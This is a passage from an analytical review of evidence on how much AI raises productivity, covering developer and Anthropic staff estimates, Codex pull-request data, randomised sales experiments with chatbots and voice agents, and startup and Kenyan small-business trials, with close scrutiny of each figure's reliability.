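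The same problem affects estimates for the whole economy. Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, who work at Anthropic, estimated that Claude could raise productivity by about 17%. They found that people regularly use Claude for tasks that make up 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. METR thinks the 17% is probably too high, because the 80% describes the requests people bring to Claude. A translator may save that much time on the paragraphs they give Claude but not on all the translation they did before. If people mostly bring Claude paragraphs that nobody would have paid to have translated, even an enormous speedup adds little value.

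### Pull requests to OpenAI's Codex

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, adapted Deng's method to the public repository where OpenAI develops its coding agent, Codex. Epoch asked three AI models how long one experienced engineer would need to make each merged change by hand, and used the middle estimate. It spread those hours evenly over the days people had worked on the change, then added up the daily totals for 41 core contributors.

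In the second quarter of 2026, these contributors did work that would have taken at least 24 hours unaided on 8% of their working days. The figure was 2% a year earlier, but that was only two of 101 working days. In the third quarter of 2025, it was 0.7% of 422 working days, so the rise since then may be steeper than the year-on-year comparison suggests.

Even so, most days fell far short of a tenfold gain, which would mean doing in eight hours what would take 80 without AI. In the latest quarter, three-quarters of working days produced less than 12 hours' worth of work by that measure. Contributors may have spent part of those days in meetings or on other projects, which the totals would not count. For the changes themselves, Epoch considers its figures an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

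The three models ranked pull requests in nearly the same order, but on the median pull request, the highest estimate of hours was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch also gave the models the code changes and their descriptions instead of full session logs, so Deng's comparison with human estimates does not directly apply. The trend over time is more reliable than the estimated hours themselves, provided the models make the same kind of mistake in both years. That may not be true if AI-written code has become wordier, because the extra code could lead a model to overestimate the work involved.

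### Four times the output, or four hours a week

In one of Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, conducted in August 2025, respondents reported an average productivity gain of 50%, up from 20% a year before, and said they used Claude in 59% of their work. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. The responses were not anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledges that keen users may have been more likely to reply.

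In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams, who by then had access to Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Limiting the estimate to such projects should exclude some of the low-value extra work. Anthropic still expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. The estimate also isn't directly comparable with the 1.5 from seven months earlier, because the two polls covered different groups and asked different questions.

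Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research complained that a fourfold gain can mean several things. It could mean that AI helps as much as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, that it helps as much as having four times as many employees, or only that this week's tasks would have taken four times as long without it. Greenblatt considers extra employees much less useful than the same increase in everyone's speed. The claim that ten people can do the work of a hundred compares AI to extra employees, so it is somewhat easier to satisfy than a claim that each of the ten works ten times as fast.

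Estimates from ordinary companies are far smaller. Reock's *AI-assisted engineering* reports survey results from DX, which sells software for measuring developer productivity. Reock is DX's deputy chief technology officer. The data come from close to 500 companies between October 2025 and February 2026. Developers said AI saved them an average of 3.9 hours a week, up from 3.6 the quarter before. On a 40-hour week, that means doing 40 hours' work in 36.1, a multiplier of about 1.1. People who used AI every day reported saving 4.7 hours, a multiplier of only 1.13.

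DX's records of code point to a similar gain, with pull requests rising by only 10–15% between November 2024 and February 2026. But developers for whom DX had no record of AI use still reported saving 3.3 hours a week. Reock concludes that they use personal accounts their employers can't see. Some people may also give a plausible-sounding number regardless of what they actually do.

Part of the gap between 1.1 and 4 is surely real, since Anthropic's researchers had a stronger model than the public and good reason to learn to use it well. But the form of the question also affects the answers. To report a tenfold gain as hours saved, a developer would have to say that AI saved 36 hours of a 40-hour week, which few people would say after working all 40. Developers asked how many times as much they produced can give any number. DX also had people choose from a fixed list of answers, which can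 hide unusually large savings.

Reock's account of the DX data is inconsistent about whether smaller companies gain more. Reock writes in one place that daily users save the most time at companies with fewer than 200 engineers, but in another that developers at companies with 1,000 to 5,000 engineers save more than those at smaller companies, regardless of how often they use AI.

### How far to trust the numbers

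Deng argues that the transcript method is precise enough to tell whether a person is 1x, 10x or 100x as fast. Given an error of up to threefold in either direction, Staff A's factor of 11.6 could be anything from about 4 to 35 for the tasks in question, so both no gain and a hundredfold gain are unlikely. The method cannot distinguish 1.2 from 1.5, a difference that matters to a firm deciding whether to hire. Most of the known errors push the factor upwards, so the method is better at ruling out a very high multiplier than at confirming one.

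Survey answers are similarly useful for checking claims of tenfold gains. An error as large as the one in METR's first trial can make a slowdown look like a gain, but workers would still notice a tenfold gain. If such gains were common among technical workers in early 2026, the median in METR's survey would be well above 2 or 3.

Repeating the same question can also show whether gains are growing, as long as people are about equally wrong each time. But Kwa argues that people probably exaggerate more as the gains grow, because the more AI speeds them up, the more time they can spend on work that is fun or easy to delegate rather than valuable. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would at least let it compare this year's forecasts with next year's answers. It also recommends asking managers about their employees, because managers may be less biased about the gains.

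METR also asked people how much pay they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary, but METR considers this weak evidence because the answers varied widely and most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer. METR suggests repeating the question and then taking AI away from some respondents for a month, to give people a reason to answer carefully. Founders would be good people to ask, since they keep much more of the value AI adds to their firms.

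## Experiments on AI in selling

A salesperson's output is easier to value than a developer's because every sale has a price. Researchers have therefore tested AI's effect on revenue instead of on counts such as pull requests. In most of their experiments, AI raised sales by between 0% and 16%, though in one telemarketing experiment it nearly doubled them. Nobody seems to have published a randomised result on AI for people who sell to other businesses, the group that the "100x salesperson" claim is mostly about.

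### Which parts of a sale AI does

A sale to another business usually has five stages: finding possible customers, contacting them, meeting the ones who are interested, closing the deal and later persuading the customer to renew.

AI can do much of the work of finding and contacting potential customers by itself, and companies like 11x sell agents for this work. At later stages of a sale, it mostly helps a person. *How AI Agents Will Transform B2B Sales* (2025), by the consulting firm BCG, describes agents for nearly every stage, including some that search for and score leads, some that draft proposals and prices, and some that watch for customers who seem likely to leave. BCG expects the amount of human oversight to depend on the size of the business and the kind of sale.

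Salesforce, which makes sales software, surveyed 4,050 sales professionals in 22 countries for its *State of Sales* report. It found that 87% of sales organisations use AI for tasks like finding prospects, forecasting, scoring leads or drafting emails, and that 54% of sellers have used an AI agent. Most of these tasks come before anyone talks to a customer, but AI sometimes handles the sale itself when the product is simple and standardised. Allstate's chief executive told analysts in 2026 that AI was already closing insurance policies in three American states, according to PYMNTS's *State Farm Bets on AI to Take Back Number One*.

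Amit Bendov, chief executive of the sales-software company Gong, told VentureBeat that salespeople spend 77% of their time on tasks that don't involve customers, a figure he took from Forrester. If AI did all of those tasks instantly, then by Amdahl's law a salesperson could get about 4.3 times as much done (1/0.23). Even this assumes that the salesperson can fill the freed time with customers who are just as likely to buy. A much larger gain is possible only if AI also talks to the customers.

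### How 100x becomes 4x

This example uses invented numbers to show how a hundredfold gain at one stage shrinks on the way to a sale. A salesperson sends 1,000 messages a month, and an AI agent raises that to 100,000. The reply rate falls from 3% to 0.3% because the agent has to write to less suitable people and everyone receives more of these messages. A third of those who reply agree to a meeting, and one meeting in five leads to a sale. One person can hold at most 40 meetings a month.

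| Stage | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages sent | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Replies | 30 | 300 | 10 |
| People who agree to meet | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Meetings held | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Sales | 2 | 8 | 4 |

The salesperson's time is the tightest limit here. If the reply rate had stayed at 3%, 1,000 people would have agreed to meet, but the salesperson could still have held only 40 meetings and made 8 sales. If AI could hold meetings as well as the salesperson does, all 100 meetings agreed to at the lower reply rate would take place and sales would rise to 20, a multiplier of 10. The lower reply rate would then keep the multiplier from reaching 100.

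The salesperson could also use AI to choose whom to meet. Of the 100 people who agree to a meeting, 20 would eventually buy. If AI could identify most of those 20 in advance, 40 meetings might produce 15 or more sales instead of 8. In this example, using AI to choose prospects would help more than another tenfold increase in messages.

A small firm may also run out of people to write to. An agent that sends 100,000 messages a month sends 1.2 million a year, but many business products have only a few thousand possible buyers.

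#### Have reply rates really collapsed?

According to a widely repeated statistic, the average response rate to cold emails (sales emails the recipient did not ask for) fell from 8.5% in 2019 to 3.43% in 2026. TechRound attributes the figures to a report by Instantly, which sells software for sending such emails, and says industry analysts blame a flood of AI-generated outreach. *The State of Cold Email 2026* (2026), by Instantly's competitor SmartReach, also starts from 8.5% but puts the current average at 5%.

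Shno, a site that collects such statistics, traces an 8.5% response rate to a study by the marketing site Backlinko. If the 2019 starting figure comes from that study, the supposed decline compares two samples that different companies collected from different senders, so it can't show how the rate changed for any sender.

Another large dataset gives a far lower reply rate. Boomerang's *Cold Email Reply Rate Benchmarks 2026* reports that campaigns run by the agency Belkins in 2025 received 34,393 replies to 7,530,489 emails, or about 0.45%. Boomerang attributes most disagreements about reply rates to the choice of denominator. For example, if a firm emails each prospect five times and 2.5% eventually answer, the rate is 2.5% per prospect but 0.5% per email. Boomerang also considers most figures showing a year-on-year "collapse" in reply rates unreliable.

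Other vendor statistics also conflict. Shno quotes the email company Snov.io as saying that winning one deal takes about 464 cold emails. Belkins got one reply per 219 emails. If both figures described typical campaigns, nearly half of all replies would have to end in a sale.

Sending more automated outreach could still plausibly lower reply rates, since a buyer who receives ten times as many sales emails won't have ten times as long to answer them. But these sources contain no reliable estimate of how much, so the tenfold fall in the example remains an assumption.

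### Choosing whom to talk to

AI that picks promising customers has produced solid gains, even before chatbots could write well. *Artificial Intelligence and Customer Acquisition in Retail Financial Services* (Liu, 2024) analyses an experiment with about 11,000 agents of a Chinese insurance agency in late 2021. The agency's app already showed the agents how people had responded to their adverts on the social network WeChat. A randomly chosen group also saw an AI score of how likely each person was to buy. Both groups had the same raw information, so the experiment tested only whether having AI process that information helped.

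Agents who saw the score sold 14% more insurance, measured by premiums, and earned 16% more commission. They focused more on people with high scores, and most of the extra sales came from new clients. But they also learned less about how risky those clients were, and signed up riskier ones. The insurer has to pay these clients' claims, so the 14% increase overstates how much it gained from the extra sales.

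*From Mundane to Creative*, by Luo, Jia and colleagues, describes an experiment at a telemarketing company that sold credit cards. The company's agents had spent most of their time trying to get through to people and dealing with those who hung up. In the experiment, a bot made the first contact and passed only customers who showed interest to a person, who then tried to make the sale.

In an experiment published in 2023 and summarised by Temple University's Translational Research Center, researchers randomly assigned 3,144 prospective customers to teams with or without the bot. The teams had 40 agents in total. The share of customers who took a credit card nearly doubled with AI. Agents who had help from the bot also answered 2.33 times as many questions that went beyond the bot's training, and the researchers attribute the whole increase in sales to these better answers. This is the largest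 gain in this group of experiments for people working with AI, and it came from a job in which the bot could take over a long and tedious first stage.

In the telemarketing experiment, skilled agents gained the most, while less skilled ones found the work more stressful because they no longer had easy calls between the difficult ones. In the insurance experiment, agents with less education or experience gained more. This is probably because the insurance score improved a judgement that weaker agents made badly, while the telemarketing bot took over the easy part of the job and left agents the persuading. A founder who is good at selling but has no time to look for customers might therefore benefit more from a tool like the bot than a founder who is bad at selling.

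### Bots that make the whole call

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had bots do the persuading too. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a tightly structured sales call from either a bot or a person.

When customers didn't know they were talking to a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers did and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew it was a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. The drop was smaller if the bot identified itself later or if the customer had used AI before.

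The journal's publisher announced the study under the title *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times Compared to Some Human Employees*. The fourfold figure compares a bot that did not identify itself with inexperienced employees. Compared with proficient employees, the multiplier was 1. For a bot that identified itself immediately, it was about 0.2 compared with proficient employees and about 0.8 compared with inexperienced ones. A vendor could therefore quote any of four multipliers from this experiment, depending on which employees the bot was compared with and whether it identified itself.

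The bots of 2019 followed scripts, but newer ones can respond to what a customer says. In *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025), seven experienced evaluators scored calls without knowing whether a person or an AI had made them. The AI did as well as people at introducing itself and explaining the product, but worse at answering objections and pushing for a sale, especially in difficult calls. The developers then used the evaluators' comments to improve the agent, which brought its performance much closer to that of people. The evaluators scored how the calls sounded, so the results don't show whether customers would have bought anything.

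### Seven uses of AI at an online retailer

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, provide the broadest evidence on selling to consumers. Between September 2023 and June 2024, a large international shopping platform ran randomised experiments on seven uses of generative AI, some with millions of customers. The researchers had sales data for five of them:

| Use of AI | What the control group had | Change in sales |
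| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A message that no help was available | +16.3% |
| Interpreting searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation | +2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | Human-written descriptions, if any | +2.1% |
| Writing notifications for customers' phones | Standard human-written messages | +1.6% (not significant) |
| Rewriting titles of Google ads | Titles written by people | −4.5% (not significant) |

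For the other two, the platform reported a 15% increase in its success rate when contesting disputed payments, and a 5.2% increase in customer satisfaction when AI translated live chats. Managers had chosen uses they thought were promising, so a typical use might help less.

The gains came from more people buying, while each buyer spent about as much as before. Customers did not return more products or leave worse ratings, which suggests that AI wasn't simply getting people to buy things they didn't want.

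The phone notifications show how little the number of different messages can matter. Staff had written about 2,000 messages for the control group, while AI produced almost 2.7 million versions for the treatment group, about 1,350 times as many. Yet sales rose by only 1.6%, which was not statistically significant. Only about 40% of the treatment group actually received AI-written messages, but adjusting for this raises the estimated gain to only 4%. The share of customers who bought something did rise by a statistically significant 3%, from a very low base.

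#### What 16.3% means for a small shop

The chatbot's large gain depends on what the researchers compared it with. People in the control group asked a question and learned that nobody was available to answer, which may have annoyed some of them, so Fang and colleagues also compared the chatbot with human staff. The chatbot alone did about as well as the staff. When it could pass difficult questions to a person, sales were 25% higher than with no help and 11.5% higher than with human staff alone, although the evidence for the second figure is fairly weak (p < 0.1).

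Many small sellers have nobody to answer questions at night or in other languages, so the comparison with no help is relevant to them. But the 16.3% increase applies only to customers who asked a question. If those customers bring in 10% of a shop's revenue, its total revenue would rise by about 1.6%. Fang and colleagues found some signs that newer and smaller sellers gain more from AI, but their estimates were too imprecise to confirm this.

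A large platform also earns far more from a gain of this size. The researchers estimate that the four uses with positive effects are together worth about $5 per customer per year. At that rate, a shop with 2,000 similar customers would earn an extra $10,000 a year, while a platform with 100 million would earn an extra $500 million. The platform also has the advantage of spending far less per customer to develop and test the tools.

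One of the five researchers worked for the platform and two consulted for it. The researchers caution that these are short-run effects, which competition could reduce once other retailers adopt the same tools.

### A sales agent on 100 websites

The largest recent trial tested an AI that can handle an entire online sale. Benjamin Tannenbaum, the paper's only author, is founder and chief executive of the company that sells the AI, which makes Javo, a chat agent for shopping and booking sites. The company further trained an existing open model on 4.6 million commercial conversations.

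*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports on 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites between May and September 2026. Software randomly assigned each visitor to see no agent, the agent Javo, or a similar agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On 20 sites that already employed people to chat with customers, some visitors got a human instead. Sixty sites were online shops, 25 sold travel, and 15 offered services such as language courses.

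Visitors who could use Javo brought in 10.0% more revenue than those who saw no agent, with an interval from 5.1% to 14.9%. This average includes visitors who ignored Javo, and only about 8% of visitors wrote to it. On the 20 sites with chat staff, 11.26% of the people who chatted with Javo went on to buy or book, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a human. A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with a person.

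The headlines "55 times cheaper", "10% more revenue" and "no better at selling than the existing staff" would therefore all accurately describe the same trial. The first is about the cost of one task, the second about a website's revenue compared with having no agent, and the third about how often conversations lead to a purchase.

Cutting the cost of chats by 98% may hardly affect a firm's total costs. For example, a shop might spend $2 million a year and have staff who handle 20,000 chats in that time. At the trial's prices, those chats would cost $68,000 with people and $1,200 with Javo, so switching would lower the shop's total costs by 3.3%. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because Tannenbaum counts only the cost of running and monitoring the model, and a shop would have to pay whatever the vendor charges.

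A small firm would also struggle to tell whether the agent was increasing its revenue. In planning the trial, Tannenbaum assumed that the standard deviation of revenue per visitor was 10 to 15 times the average, because most people buy nothing. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a 10% gain would then take 160,000 to 360,000 visitors in each group. A site with 20,000 visitors a month, about the smallest that the trial accepted, would need 16 to 36 months to fill both groups. A 10% gain can be worth having, but a founder who installs the agent and watches sales for a quarter will not be able to distinguish it from no gain.

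#### Why disclosure mattered less

Javo did as well as human staff even though it told visitors that it was an AI, a disclosure that had sharply reduced sales for the bots in *Machines vs. Humans*. Customers may have become used to AI since 2019, and the earlier experiment had already found a smaller drop among those with some experience of it. The settings also differed, because the 2019 bots phoned people who had not asked for a call, while people who wrote to Javo were already on a shop's website and had chosen to talk to an AI. The trial gives little reason to think that customers now welcome sales calls or cold emails from machines.

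The comparison with human staff may be skewed too, because visitors who are happy to chat with an AI and those who are happy to chat with a person may not have been equally likely to buy. The staff were also ordinary employees with a median of about two years in the job, and Tannenbaum acknowledges that the trial doesn't show how Javo compares with expert salespeople on real customers.

#### Reasons for caution

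Some of the paper's details are inconsistent. Tannenbaum planned to call Javo "non-inferior" to human staff if the data ruled out a shortfall of more than 10% in conversions, but the results use a limit of 7%. The conclusion holds under either limit because the interval for the difference runs from −5.0% to 6.0%. An appendix lists deviations from "the registered plan", although Tannenbaum says elsewhere that the paper makes no claim of registration or independent statistical review. Many of the sites also came from Tannenbaum's own network of clients.

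Javo brought in 16.9% more revenue per visitor than the GPT-5.2 agent, but only 10.0% more than no agent at all. Together, these figures imply that the GPT-5.2 agent reduced revenue by about 6% (1.100/1.169 = 0.94), though the uncertainty is large enough that its true effect may have been zero. A 6% loss would be surprising because more than nine in ten visitors never used the chat window, and Tannenbaum doesn't comment on it. If the result is real, a founder who puts a general-purpose model on a website may gain nothing. Fang and colleagues found the opposite for their chatbot, though only among people who had asked for help.

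In a follow-up paper, *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (2026), Tannenbaum calls the trial "company-affiliated" and says it does not establish why Javo sold more than the general-purpose model. Until someone outside the company repeats it, the 10.0% is best treated as a vendor's result, though from an unusually well-designed trial. But the figure is consistent with the independent evidence and far below what vendors of sales agents usually promise.

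### People who sell to businesses

None of these experiments covers the kind of salesperson Tunguz had in mind, who sells software to companies over weeks or months. A customer can decide to buy a sofa in one conversation, but a company buying software may involve its finance, legal and security staff. Faster emails from the seller won't speed up their decisions.

The best-known figure on salespeople who use AI comes from a report by Gong. According to VentureBeat, Gong found that sales teams that regularly use AI tools bring in 77% more revenue per salesperson than teams that don't. (The match with Forrester's 77% is a coincidence.) Gong based the report on a survey of 3,048 sales leaders and records of 7.1 million potential deals at 3,613 companies.

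Even with this much data, a selection effect could produce most of the gap. Suppose a salesperson brings in $1.2 million a year at firms that sell to large companies and $400,000 at firms that sell to small ones, and that AI makes no difference. If 80% of the teams that use AI sell to large companies, the AI users average $1.04 million per person. If 25% of the other teams do, the non-users average $600,000. The AI users would then appear 73% more productive, but the whole difference would come from the size of their customers.

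Higher sales could also lead teams to adopt AI, since they would have more money to spend on software. Gong sells AI tools to sales teams, so it has an interest in crediting AI for the difference.

Other figures in the same report are hard to reconcile with a large effect. The share of salespeople who met their sales target fell from 52% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, while AI was spreading quickly. Gong found that salespeople won about the same share of their deals as before but worked on fewer deals. Targets may have risen or demand may have weakened, so this doesn't prove that AI was useless. But if AI had freed up much of their time, one would expect them to work on more deals.

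Gartner, a research firm, has a possible explanation. It estimates that AI saves salespeople an average of 4.8 hours a week, according to IT-Online. On a 40-hour week, that is a multiplier of at most 1.14, close to what developers told DX. In Gartner's early 2026 survey of 210 sales leaders, 72% of sales organisations reported putting little of the saved time back into valuable sales work. A quarter of organisations reported a return of 50% or more on their AI spending, while a fifth reported a loss of at least 50%.

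#### The missing experiment

The main gap in the evidence on selling is the lack of randomised results on business-to-business salespeople, though at least one suitable trial exists. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (Bloom and Moore, 2026) registers a study of a large technology firm that gave generative AI tools to sales and support staff chosen at random from a group of thousands. The tools included an assistant that listens to calls and suggests what to say. The firm ran the experiment for several quarters in 2024 and 2025 before giving the tools to everyone.

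The design deals with several of the problems above. Each customer company spoke only to employees with the tools or only to employees without them, so the two groups could not affect the same deal. Bloom and Moore will measure separately how often staff pitch and how often they win, which should show whether AI helps them pitch more often or more successfully. They also plan to check whether staff learn from the tools, or whether average performance rises only because weaker sellers leave. However, the firm's analysts run the calculations, and the researchers see only the combined results.

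A smaller trial in China, described in *The Impact of Generative AI on Employee Performance* (Wu and Xu, 2025), covers about 500 counsellors who sell courses to parents. Wu and Xu planned to encourage about a third of them to use a ChatGPT-based tool and to compare how many customers renewed in each group. All the counsellors had access to the tool, so the trial can measure the effect of being encouraged to use AI but not the full effect of having it.

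Neither team appears to have published results yet. When Bloom and Moore publish, their figures will cover the tools of 2024 and 2025, which mostly advised a human seller and could not run a campaign by themselves.

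## Randomised experiments on small firms

A developer can merge more code, or a salesperson send more emails, without the firm earning any more. Experiments that randomly assign AI to whole firms count customers and revenue instead, so their results reflect both gains on some tasks and losses on others. These experiments are rare because each firm is a single observation, and revenue varies so much from one to the next that researchers need hundreds of firms. The trials by Fang and colleagues also measured revenue, but they tested features that one very large platform had installed.

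Only two experiments on small firms seem to have published results. In one, startups earned almost twice as much when their founders had learned how other firms reorganised work around AI. The other tested an AI adviser in 2023 and found no clear average effect.

### 515 startups with the same tools

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports on 515 startups that joined an online accelerator, a training programme for new companies, at the business school INSEAD in autumn 2025. The median team had four people (Nielsen, *Redesigning Workflows for AI*). Just over half of the startups had already launched a product, and about a third had revenue (Buteau, *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*).

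Every firm received about $25,000 worth of AI credits and tools, along with three hours of technical training a week on subjects such as building agents. The two groups attended different weekly one-hour workshops. The 260 control firms studied general entrepreneurship, such as how to define an ideal customer or test an idea cheaply. The 255 treated firms studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI, and their founders could also attend talks by people who run such companies.

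Over about ten weeks, the two groups moved apart:

| Outcome | Treated firms compared with control firms |
| --- | --- |
| Uses of AI found | 8.8 against 6.1 (1.44 times as many) |
| Tasks completed | 1.12 times as many |
| Launched a product | 4.7 percentage points more likely |
| Won paying customers | 11 percentage points more likely (1.18 times) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as much |
| Outside capital sought | About $220,000 less (a fall of 39.5%) |
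| Staff sought | No change |

The extra tasks were all internal, such as building the product, designing web pages or making financial projections. Treated founders did not talk to more customers or pitch to more investors than the others.

### The mapping problem

Kim and colleagues think many firms gain little from AI because they don't know where to use it. They call this the mapping problem, which they define as "discovering where and how AI creates value within a firm's production process". People tend to ask AI to speed up the task in front of them, even if that task wasn't holding the firm back.

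Founders in the treatment group studied companies including FazeShift, which automates collecting money that customers owe. Nielsen describes the usual process as eight steps in which a clerk moves data between a spreadsheet, an accounting program and a bank's website, and then emails the customer. FazeShift had AI pull the records, match the payments and send the emails, so that people deal only with the exceptions. The more obvious use of AI would have been just to draft the email.

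For example, suppose each of the eight steps takes ten minutes. If AI halves the time for the email, an invoice takes 75 minutes instead of 80, a speedup of 1.07. If AI does the whole sequence and one invoice in ten needs half an hour of a person's time, the average invoice takes three minutes of that time, a speedup of about 27. The same model could produce either result. But a four-person startup doesn't send many invoices, so it would have to find similar changes in product development or sales to get much more done overall.

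Two of the other cases were about product development. The founder of Ryz Labs gives the same product description to several AI coding tools and tests the resulting versions on users, instead of spending months on a single version. At Gamma, which makes presentation software, one product manager can ship features that used to take a team. The company also has a new job to fill, designing tests of whether the AI's changes improve the product.

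The way the firms used AI supports this explanation. Both groups used it about equally for research, writing and drafting sales messages, but the treated firms used it more for product development, strategy and automating whole workflows. Founders with technical backgrounds did not gain noticeably more than others, which suggests that the main obstacle was not a lack of knowledge about how to build with AI.

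The researchers also estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by about 26%. Compounded over 2.7 extra uses, that gives roughly the same 1.9, so it is not separate evidence. The estimate also assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by leading founders to more uses of AI, which is doubtful because some of the lessons would have been useful without AI. Selling early, for example, is good advice for almost any startup. The founder of Ranger, another of the companies, sold software testing as a manual service from the first day, automated it later and put off raising money.

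### What the 1.9 compares

The 1.9 figure measures what founders gain from learning where to use AI, on top of having the tools and knowing how to operate them. It doesn't measure the effect of adopting AI, because the control firms had adopted it too and had found six uses for it on average. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, nevertheless puts the result under a heading about startups that adopt AI doing better than those that don't.

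The full effect of AI could be larger than 1.9 times, because the control firms presumably benefited from it too. The experiment did not test how much they benefited, and the amount is unknown. For the treated firms to be earning ten times what they would have earned without AI, the control firms would have to be earning more than five times what they would have without it (10/1.9 ≈ 5.3).

The 90% rise in revenue is also odd, given that the number of tasks rose by only 12%. In the records of shipped code, by contrast, volume grew much faster than anything close to value. The treated founders may have chosen better things to work on, as the mapping problem would lead us to expect, or a few firms may have done extremely well.

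### How much depends on a few firms

Revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, a range that includes only about 25 of the roughly 255 firms in each group. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one of the successes, a startup with no technical staff that used AI to classify work, check compliance and price bids. It went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue and four paying customers during the programme.

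A few firms like that could account for the whole difference. Suppose, for illustration, that 250 control firms earned an average of $2,000 each, or $500,000 in total. The same number of treated firms would then have earned $950,000. Twelve startups earning $40,000 each would be enough to make up the extra $450,000, even if no other treated firm earned more than it would have otherwise.

A blogger's notes on the full paper, *The Mapping Problem*, describe a chart in which 48.1% of control firms and 46.6% of treated firms had any revenue. The chart presumably shows the end of the programme, since only about a third of firms had revenue at the start. If so, more than half the firms in each group earned nothing, and learning about AI-based companies did not change the typical firm's revenue. The 1.9 would come entirely from higher revenue among the firms that had any.

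The chart is hard to reconcile with the result on paying customers. If an 11-point rise is an 18% increase, then about 61% of control firms and 72% of treated firms had won paying customers, but far fewer had revenue. Some may have signed customers who hadn't paid yet, or founders may have understood the two questions differently. Either way, the increase in customers is probably the more reliable finding, because a few very successful firms couldn't account for it.

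To limit the effect of extreme values, Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) proposed capping financial figures at the 90th and 95th percentiles in their registration of the trial, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*. If the 1.9 ratio uses capped figures, one very successful firm cannot explain it, though a couple of dozen good results still could. The paper's abstract gives neither a confidence interval for the ratio nor the firms' revenue in dollars. The interval is probably wide because revenue is so uneven, and a ratio of 1.9 means much less if most of these firms were earning a few hundred dollars a month than if they were earning tens of thousands.

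Kim and colleagues registered revenue as a secondary outcome. The three primary outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress and whether the firm was still operating six months after the programme. The paper is dated March 2026, too early to include the six-month result.

### Founders' own reports

The data come mainly from surveys that founders filled in every week. The founders were competing for $100,000 in seed funding and preparing to pitch to investors, so they had reasons to make their revenue look good. Both groups had these reasons, so the ratio between their revenues need not be affected. The treated founders, however, had spent weeks hearing how AI transforms companies, which may have made them keener to report such changes in their own.

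Two people independently checked every reported use of AI and removed duplicates, and a third settled disagreements. But founders who had spent weeks on examples of AI use would be better at noticing and listing their own, so some of the 44% could reflect better reporting rather than more use.

The figures on capital and staff describe how much money founders wanted to raise and which skills they wanted to hire, not what they did. An 18% better chance of having customers might have made founders feel less need for investors. The workshops could also have lowered the capital figure directly, since Ranger's story is partly about not raising money early. The 39.5% fall therefore doesn't show that AI replaced anything worth $220,000. Among the most successful firms, the treated ones actually raised more investment. Similarly, founders' unchanged wish to hire doesn't show that headcount stayed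 the same. The INSEAD working paper *AI-Native Firms* finds that firms built around AI employ about 25% fewer people than comparable startups, but those firms weren't randomly assigned to be built that way.

The researchers also did not measure the quality of the work. *The Mapping Problem* describes a startup that used the AI agent Manus as a "clinical affairs specialist" to plan trials, apparently without an expert to check the plans, and another that replaced a part-time designer. Misreading a drug regulator's rule could cost such a firm far more than the salary it saved, and ten weeks is too short for such a mistake to come to light.

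Despite all this, the experiment is the best evidence so far that AI can raise a small firm's sales as well as its activity. The researchers assigned the firms at random, few dropped out, and the control group got workshops of the same length, so attention alone is unlikely to explain the result. The firms used tools from autumn 2025, and newer agents can take over longer tasks. The most useful next step would be for researchers to repeat the experiment, measure revenue from bank or payment records, and follow the firms for a year or more.

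### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Koning had already worked on an experiment that gave small firms AI without lessons on where to use it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 business owners in Kenya, recruited in 2023 through Facebook advertisements. They ran fast-food stalls, poultry farms, clothes shops and internet cafés, and their profits averaged about 19,550 shillings (roughly $120) a month. The researchers gave 322 of them an adviser, run on OpenAI's GPT-4, that answered questions over WhatsApp. The other 318 received a standard business guide, which almost nobody used.

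Over the next two months, the adviser had no clear effect on average. The estimated effect on an index combining revenue and profit was 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.16. Given how much these businesses' takings varied, that range is roughly from 8% less money to 20% more. The result is compatible with a modest benefit but rules out anything like a doubling.

The average hides a difference between stronger and weaker businesses, which the researchers had planned to test for. Businesses that had been doing better than the median gained about 15%, while the rest lost about 8%. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in *Management Science*, reports a loss of nearly 10%. The loss is more certain than the gain, because its interval excludes zero (−0.15 to −0.03 standard deviations), while the interval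 for the gain just includes it (−0.02 to 0.38).

Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each. Weaker owners were more likely to cut prices or pay for advertising, which lowers profit unless it brings in enough new customers. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their own business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes one who rented out gaming accessories in an internet café and a car-wash owner who began selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

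Some of the control group may already have been using AI. In the published appendix, Otis and colleagues report that 38% of control owners used ChatGPT at least once a week before the experiment. According to the magazine article, however, 80% of participants had never used any such tool. If the 38% figure is right, the experiment partly compared one chatbot with another and would understate the effect of having AI at all.

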